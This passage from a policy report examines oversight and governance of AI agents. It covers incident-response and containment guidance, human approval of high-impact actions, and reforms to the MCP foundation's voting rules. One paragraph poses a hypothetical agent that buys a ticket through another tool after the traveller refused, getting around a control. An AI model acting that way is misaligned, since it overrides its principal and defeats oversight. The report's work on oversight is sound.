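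Its autumn publications deal mainly with identity, attacks and incidents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authority. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems and ways to reduce the damage. The draft is meant to supply common terms for later standards and is open for public comment until 18 December.

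NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. Future work includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to security incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which several US agencies now use instead of "AI".

The most detailed text on supervising agents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents can use it too. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several match the oversight functions:

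- Permission: give an agent only the access it needs for its task.
- Record: collect, keep and analyse evidence.
- Interruption: build ways to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly.
- Containment: limit network access to an approved list where possible, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway.

None of the ten headings covers a person's approval before an action. The agencies also define a "control incident" narrowly, requiring significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an agent misread an invitation and booked the wrong week, that would probably not qualify. If it bought the ticket through another tool after the traveller had refused, that probably would, because the agent had got around a control. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

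Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported on the practices soon after publication. Parnes (2026), in a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the playbook leaves victims exposed, very probably referring to the same practices. Two of the practices concern coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly, and another recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But all of this is voluntary, so if an agent from a laboratory's test broke into an airline's systems, the document would give the airline no right to be told.

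### Canada and the joint guidance on adoption

Canada's AI safety institute has published guidance on containing agents, developed by researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes a playbook for keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, which organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reports that it covers restricting an agent's access (permission) and limiting the damage if something goes wrong (containment). MCP requires very little containment, so the guidance is a useful addition to the protocol, but it is not binding.

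Human approval gets more attention in guidance that Australia's cyber security agency issued with its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the partners listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies recommend that a person approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. They also recommend that each agent have a cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials.

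The joint guidance is stricter than MCP, which lets developers decide that no call needs a confirmation prompt. An organisation that follows the guidance would have to identify its high-impact actions in advance. A public buyer could write this recommendation into a contract now and ask suppliers to show which purchases, deletions or transfers require a person's approval.

### Singapore's government-founded alternative

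Singapore has combined official guidance with a foundation of its own. In January 2026 its technology and media regulator, IMDA, published a governance framework for agentic AI that includes limits on what agents can do and meaningful human responsibility for them. IMDA had set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop open-source tools for testing AI. The foundation's charter gives companies most of the formal votes, so it may be less of a public alternative to the AAIF than it appears.

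Under the charter of the AI Verify Foundation, each Premier Member appoints one voting representative to the governing committee. General Members have no vote on the committee. The Premier Members elect the chair, who can appoint additional non-voting representatives. Changing the charter requires approval from two-thirds of the Premier Members' representatives.

Some of its rules are better than the AAIF's. No single member can veto amendments, and two-thirds of the voting representatives must attend before the committee can decide anything. With nine Premier Members, six would have to attend and at least four would have to agree. It is less open, though, because committee meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise, while anyone can watch the AAIF's Technical Committee.

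The charter describes much of the committee's work as "guidance" and says that Premier and General Members are not legal members of the company behind the foundation. Ultimate control therefore lies outside the committee, with a company that IMDA owns. This lets IMDA, a public authority, intervene if the sponsors' interests conflict with the foundation's purpose. However, it does not give users a vote, and a different government could use the same control for purposes they dislike.

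The two foundations also do different work. AI Verify produces tests rather than protocols, so it could host a test of whether agents and servers follow a rule on confirmation, but it couldn't make MCP's maintainers adopt one.

### Whether official adoption would help

The best argument for official adoption is that it can reach companies that have no commercial reason to protect users. An airline that earns more from non-refundable tickets may ignore a foundation's recommendation, but a legal duty would apply to both it and its competitors, so it would not have to fear losing sales to a rival with fewer confirmation prompts.

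Another benefit is that people who don't work for an AAIF sponsor get a chance to stop a bad text. National bodies vote on a submission to ISO and IEC, and the Commission assesses a harmonised standard before it takes effect. Reviewers may still miss a text's flaws, and the ISO and IEC vote comes too late for much redesign because the specification is already finished.

Governments could also make the AAIF's problems worse by requiring MCP by name. A rival with a better way of recording approvals would then have to support MCP as well, even where MCP was weaker. The eight Platinum members would keep their control and gain official backing for the standard. A purchasing rule covering only a few agencies would have a smaller effect than a law covering every seller.

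The objection that formal standardisation is slow is strongest when a formal body writes the text from the start. OSI had government support and still lost to TCP/IP, and the AI Act's standards have missed their first deadline by well over a year. OpenChain needed only seven months because its text was already finished when it was submitted. But the text changed very little in that time, so a government that wants quick adoption has to accept most of what the sponsors wrote or insist on changes before submission.

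It can avoid part of this choice by requiring a result instead of a protocol. OMB's circular reminds agencies to base standards on performance rather than design when appropriate. A performance rule might bar a seller from charging a customer until the seller receives the confirmation it requested. Products using MCP, A2A or a future rival could all comply, and the rule would still apply after any of those protocols was updated. Buyers could use the refusal test to check whether a product complies.

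A rule of this kind is not enough when companies have to pass information to each other, such as the limit on an approved deposit. A government then has to either name one format or accept several and require reliable translation between them. Naming a small, stable format for approvals would be safer than naming the whole of MCP, most of which has nothing to do with oversight.

For the consumer group, public purchasing is probably the quickest of the three routes. A government department that books thousands of flights could use its next travel contract to require sellers to wait for confirmation, without first deciding whether the AAIF is a consensus body. Airlines that wanted the contract would have to change their servers, and could then offer the same protection to all their other customers.

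## Changes that would give safety interests more weight

A government travel contract can make airlines' servers wait for confirmation, but it does not change who decides what MCP requires. When the consumer group wants another rule, the same eight companies and their employees will decide whether to adopt it. Other open-source projects and standards bodies have tried several ways of sharing such decisions. Adopting most of them would require the consent of the people who now hold the votes at the AAIF or in MCP.

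### Seats for users and civil society

People affected by agents' mistakes have almost no votes at the AAIF, and joining does not help them much. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, among the new members of May 2026. It joined in the Associate tier, which has no vote.

The CNCF gives some users more power. The organisations it classes as end users elect two of the eleven members of its technical committee, and the chair of their advisory board sits on the governing board. A majority of the advisory board can also put a subject before the technical committee, under the charter of CNCF (2015), updated in December 2023. But the advisory board's recommendations are "advisory only", so the committee can ignore them.

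The advisory board's access has improved since its first election in 2023. That December, the governing board approved the chair's role as the users' representative with no votes against, according to minutes from CNCF (2024). The two boards and the technical committee met jointly in December 2025, as CNCF (2026) records. According to CNCF's *End User Technical Advisory Board*, the advisory board also approves reference architectures for publication, which are worked examples of how organisations run the software. This is good evidence of access but not of influence, since in none of these cases did users overturn something vendors wanted.

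"End user" also has a narrow meaning at the CNCF. Ten of the first eleven members of its end-user body worked for companies, including Apple, Boeing, JPMorgan and BlackRock, and the other worked for CERN, the European physics laboratory (Dolezal, 2023). If the AAIF copied this body, its member banks would gain a voice, but travellers whose AI agent bought the wrong non-refundable ticket would still have no representative.

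The AAIF would need separate seats for researchers and civil society, and someone other than the companies on its board would have to choose who fills them. The Associate members could elect these representatives, but they include the US Army and two national laboratories as well as Consumer Reports, so a consumer seat would need to be elected by consumer groups.

### What four independent seats would change

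If the AAIF added four such seats to its nine-member board, the board would have eight Platinum representatives, one Gold representative and four independents. With all 13 voting, a simple majority would take seven votes, so seven opponents could block a motion. A two-thirds majority would take nine votes (13 × 2/3 ≈ 8.7), so five opponents could block one.

| Members voting together | Votes | Under a simple majority | Under two-thirds |
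|---|---|---|---|
| All eight Platinum | 8 | Can pass or block | Can only block |
| Five Platinum | 5 | Can do neither | Can only block |
| Four independents | 4 | Can do neither | Can do neither |
| Independents and Gold | 5 | Can do neither | Can only block |
| Independents, Gold and two Platinum | 7 | Can pass or block | Can only block |
| Independents, Gold and four Platinum | 9 | Can pass or block | Can pass or block |

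Under a simple majority, the Platinum companies could still pass a measure on their own, even if one of them voted against it. The independents' votes would matter when the companies were more divided. A safety policy that the Gold member supports currently needs four Platinum votes to pass, but it would need only two if four independents also supported it.

A two-thirds rule would instead let the independents and the Gold member together block a motion that all eight Platinum companies supported, but they would still need four Platinum votes to pass one of their own. It would therefore make sense to require a simple majority to adopt safeguards and two-thirds to remove them. The charter would have to define "safeguard" carefully, or members would argue about which threshold applied.

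The AAIF would need to add seven seats rather than four to stop the eight Platinum companies from passing motions alone under a simple majority. The board would then have 16 members, and a majority would take nine votes. The eight companies could still block a motion by voting together.

The start-up vetoes would limit these changes, probably until December 2028. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI could each veto the new seats. Even if all three allowed them, any one of them could then block a new safety policy that had passed by twelve votes to one. The vetoes that Bucknall and colleagues describe do not cover ordinary budget decisions, so the independents could help win money for a safety test straight away. The independents would have no vote on MCP's specification, which its maintainers would still control.

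The AAIF could reduce resistance by adopting the amendment now and having it take effect when the vetoes expire. The three companies would keep their current powers until then, and everyone else would know when the board would change.

Istio, a CNCF project for managing traffic between the parts of a cloud application, already has a committee with nine company seats and four elected seats. It allocates the company seats in proportion to companies' contributions, and members fill the elected seats with people from companies that received no company seats (Istio, 2026). In 2026 the elected members included an engineer from the insurer GEICO's technology arm, who brought a user's perspective. But Solo.io held four of the company seats and Microsoft three, so two firms had seven of the 13 seats. Elected seats like these do not prevent a few companies from dominating a committee if one company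 can hold several of the remaining seats.

### Elections with a limit on each employer

Kubernetes lets no company hold more than a third of the seats on its seven-member steering committee, which in practice means two. If a job change or merger puts a company over that limit, the election policy requires enough of its members to resign to bring it back within the limit.

The policy also has rules meant to keep large employers from winning elections for their staff. A candidate needs endorsements from voters at three different employers. Companies may not campaign for their employees, and candidates may not use their company's brand. Members serve two-year terms and may serve at most two in a row and four in a lifetime.

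Kubernetes' *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results* (2025) lists seven members from six companies: two from Google, which created Kubernetes, and one each from Microsoft, Red Hat, DaoCloud, Minimus and Defense Unicorns. That is a much wider spread than a company could achieve just by promising neutrality, though all seven members still worked in the software business. The voting rules help explain why they did. Kubernetes' *2026 Steering Committee Election* (2026) limits voting to members of the project's organisation with 50 contributions in the past year, and anyone else has to apply for an exception.

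MCP could hold elections for its lead maintainers, who now serve for life, and its core maintainers, who now join only by invitation. But a limit of two per employer would not guarantee a seat for anyone outside the eight Platinum companies, because each company could supply one of the eight people who vote on the specification. MCP would also need to limit the total number of Platinum employees. If they could hold only four of the eight posts, they would need at least one outside vote to accept a proposal, since acceptance takes five. They could still block any proposal by withholding their four votes.

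The drawbacks are having to hold an election every year and losing some good candidates whose employers have reached the limit. Voters may also be unable to remove someone between elections. At Kubernetes, only the steering committee can do so, with six of its seven votes. The committee also leaves technical decisions to other groups, so an MCP version would need explicit authority over the people who decide the specification. Either of MCP's lead maintainers could veto such a change.

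### Leaders chosen by lot and open to recall

In the IETF, a randomly drawn committee chooses most of the leaders. This addresses a different fault, which is that existing leaders can choose people who agree with them. The procedure of the IETF works as follows:

1. Experienced participants volunteer for the nominating committee, and its chair publishes their names.
2. The chair announces in advance which future public data will determine the draw, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.
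3. The draw selects ten voting members, with no more than two from any employer.
4. The committee takes nominations, collects confidential comments and chooses one candidate for each vacant post.
5. Another IETF body or the Internet Society, a related non-profit, confirms or rejects each candidate.

Twenty eligible participants can also petition to remove a leader, but no more than two of them may have the same employer. A new randomly drawn committee, which cannot include the leader or the petitioners, then investigates. Removal takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

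The limit per employer makes this system hard to capture. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) gives an example with 300 legitimate volunteers. Without the limit, an attacker would need 365 extra volunteers for a better-than-even chance of getting six of the ten places. With the limit, one company can't get more than two places, so at least three would have to work together. Three companies would need 771 volunteers between them, assuming the legitimate volunteers all came from different organisations. For comparison, *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (Overeinder, 2025) lists 192 people in the whole pool.

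A limit of two places per company would be a weaker safeguard for the AAIF, because its eight Platinum companies would be allowed up to 16 places in total and the committee has only ten. If most eligible volunteers worked for those companies, a fair draw could easily produce a committee made up entirely of their employees. The AAIF would have to cap their combined share, perhaps at three places, before using a similar committee to fill independent board seats.

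A lottery also can't correct a narrow pool of volunteers. BTW Media's *The NomCom Lottery and the Insider Pool*, a critical commentary, argues that the IETF's draw favours people whose employers pay for standards work. Volunteers qualify by attending three of the last five meetings, online or in person, by recently serving as a working group's chair or secretary, or by writing or editing at least two recent IETF documents. All three routes take time, though people who attend remotely no longer need to pay for flights.

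### Conflict-of-interest rules and published refusals

A conflict-of-interest policy at the AAIF would require the three Technical Committee members who also help run MCP to abstain from votes on its rivals. Because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against under the present rule, the policy would also have to change the threshold to a majority of those allowed to vote, or three of five in this case.

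Other bodies use narrower versions of this idea. When Kubernetes' steering committee decides whether two employers count as one company, only uninvolved members may vote. Serving members and election officers must also stay out of other people's campaigns. The CNCF excludes people with conflicts of interest from its end-user board's votes on removing a member. These rules require few resources, but their effect on decisions is hard to measure because no one knows how an excluded person would have voted.

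The same approach would not work for votes on MCP's specification. All of MCP's core maintainers work for Platinum members, so if everyone whose employer had a stake abstained, there might be nobody left to vote. Before voting on each safety proposal, the maintainers could instead disclose their employers' interest in it and publish an outside engineer's assessment of it.

They could also publish a register of refused safety proposals. MCP already requires reasons when maintainers reject a formal proposal, but this leaves out vulnerability reports that they decline in private and ideas that never find a sponsor. A useful entry would contain:

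- the harm the proposal was meant to prevent
- the people who decided, with their employers and votes
- the reason for refusal and the estimated work involved
- the evidence that would reopen the question

The OX Security dispute would have been a good first entry, showing who decided that the unchecked start command was expected behaviour and why. The maintainers would have to delay entries about flaws that attackers could still exploit. Kubernetes already requires its steering committee to record votes on public business publicly.

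A register needs only some staff time, and MCP's maintainers could start one without amending a charter. A binding conflict-of-interest policy at the AAIF is harder to adopt because the start-up vetoes apply to new policies.

### Paying people to represent safety interests

Independent seats are of little use if outsiders lack the resources to fill them. Opponents of these seats argue that outsiders lack the time and expertise for technical work, and some evidence supports this. Only five candidates stood for Istio's four elected seats in 2026, and the IETF told volunteers to expect nominating committee work from July to November.

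Company engineers have time for standards work largely because their employers pay for it. BTW Media cites a 2021 IETF survey in which 30% of respondents said their job required them to take part and another 48% said it allowed them to. Only a third of the time they reported was personal time. Public or philanthropic funding would give safety specialists paid time for this work too.

The European Union already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in formal standardisation, under Regulation 1025/2012. Recipients include ANEC, a consumer group, and the European Trade Union Confederation. They can comment on drafts and take part in committees, but national standards bodies cast the votes. The funding makes expert participation possible, but civil society still made up only 9% of the members whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified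 on the European AI committee.

In MCP, a funded engineer could eventually get a vote. Becoming a core maintainer takes at least 14 or 15 months and requires an invitation. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, including travel, 15 months would cost $312,500, which is less than one year of Platinum dues. The engineer could submit proposals, build prototypes and write tests long before becoming a core maintainer.

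The AAIF could afford several such people. Platinum and Gold dues come to about $9.2 million a year at list prices, and four engineers would take about 11% of that. However, a board of sponsors could stop paying anyone who became inconvenient. Fixed three-year grants awarded by an outside panel would give the engineers more independence. The Gates Foundation, which is already a member, or the US National Science Foundation, which funds security work on agent protocols, could provide the money without any change to the AAIF's rules.

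Hiring an engineer is the most practical remedy for the consumer group because the group can do it without anyone's permission. The group would still need an invitation from the core maintainers to gain a vote.

### Whether sponsors would leave

Companies that lose control of a foundation might take their projects elsewhere. But Google has stayed involved in Kubernetes despite a limit on its seats. The CNCF has also kept growing with elected technical seats and a users' representative on its board, and Nalley puts its membership at nearly 800. Successful foundations are a biased sample, though, because they don't include the companies that stayed away because of such rules.

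The risk at the AAIF depends on how many companies would leave together. A fork of MCP by Anthropic alone would probably fail, but if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all moved to one, toolmakers would probably follow. A reform that at least some of the large agent makers support would therefore be much safer than one that outsiders imposed on all of them.

Sponsors also get different things from a foundation. The Gold members have paid $200,000 each for a small share of one vote, which suggests that they highly value access, publicity or a neutral home. The founders have more control to lose, so delaying the start of new seats would matter mainly to them.

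### Whether wider boards are slower

Larger boards need more people to attend and agree. An older version of CNCF's *Maintainers Election Policy* describes a governing board of 26, with 17 Platinum members, three Gold, three Silver, the technical committee's chair and two developers. The CNCF continued to admit projects and run certification programmes with a board much larger than the AAIF's, but this does not show that it worked as quickly as a board of nine would have.

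The IETF's process is slower still. In its 2026–27 timetable, volunteers had to come forward by 30 June 2026, and the new leaders take their seats on 14 March 2027. That pace is reasonable for filling the 14 leadership posts listed in the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026), but too slow for responding to an attack.

Foundations can avoid most of this delay by keeping urgent technical work separate from elections and budgets. Kubernetes' steering committee leaves technical decisions to specialist groups, so engineers can fix a flaw without waiting for it. MCP's maintainers could likewise keep their authority over emergency fixes, provided they published their reasons afterwards and a wider group could review any lasting change to the specification.

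Absences are a more ordinary problem, especially if a voting threshold counts every seat. On a board of 13 that needs nine votes, two absent supporters have the same effect as two opponents. The CNCF suspends a technical committee member's vote after three missed meetings in a row and restores it once the member has attended two in a row. The AAIF could apply the same rule to all its representatives and let independent members name substitutes, who would also need funding.
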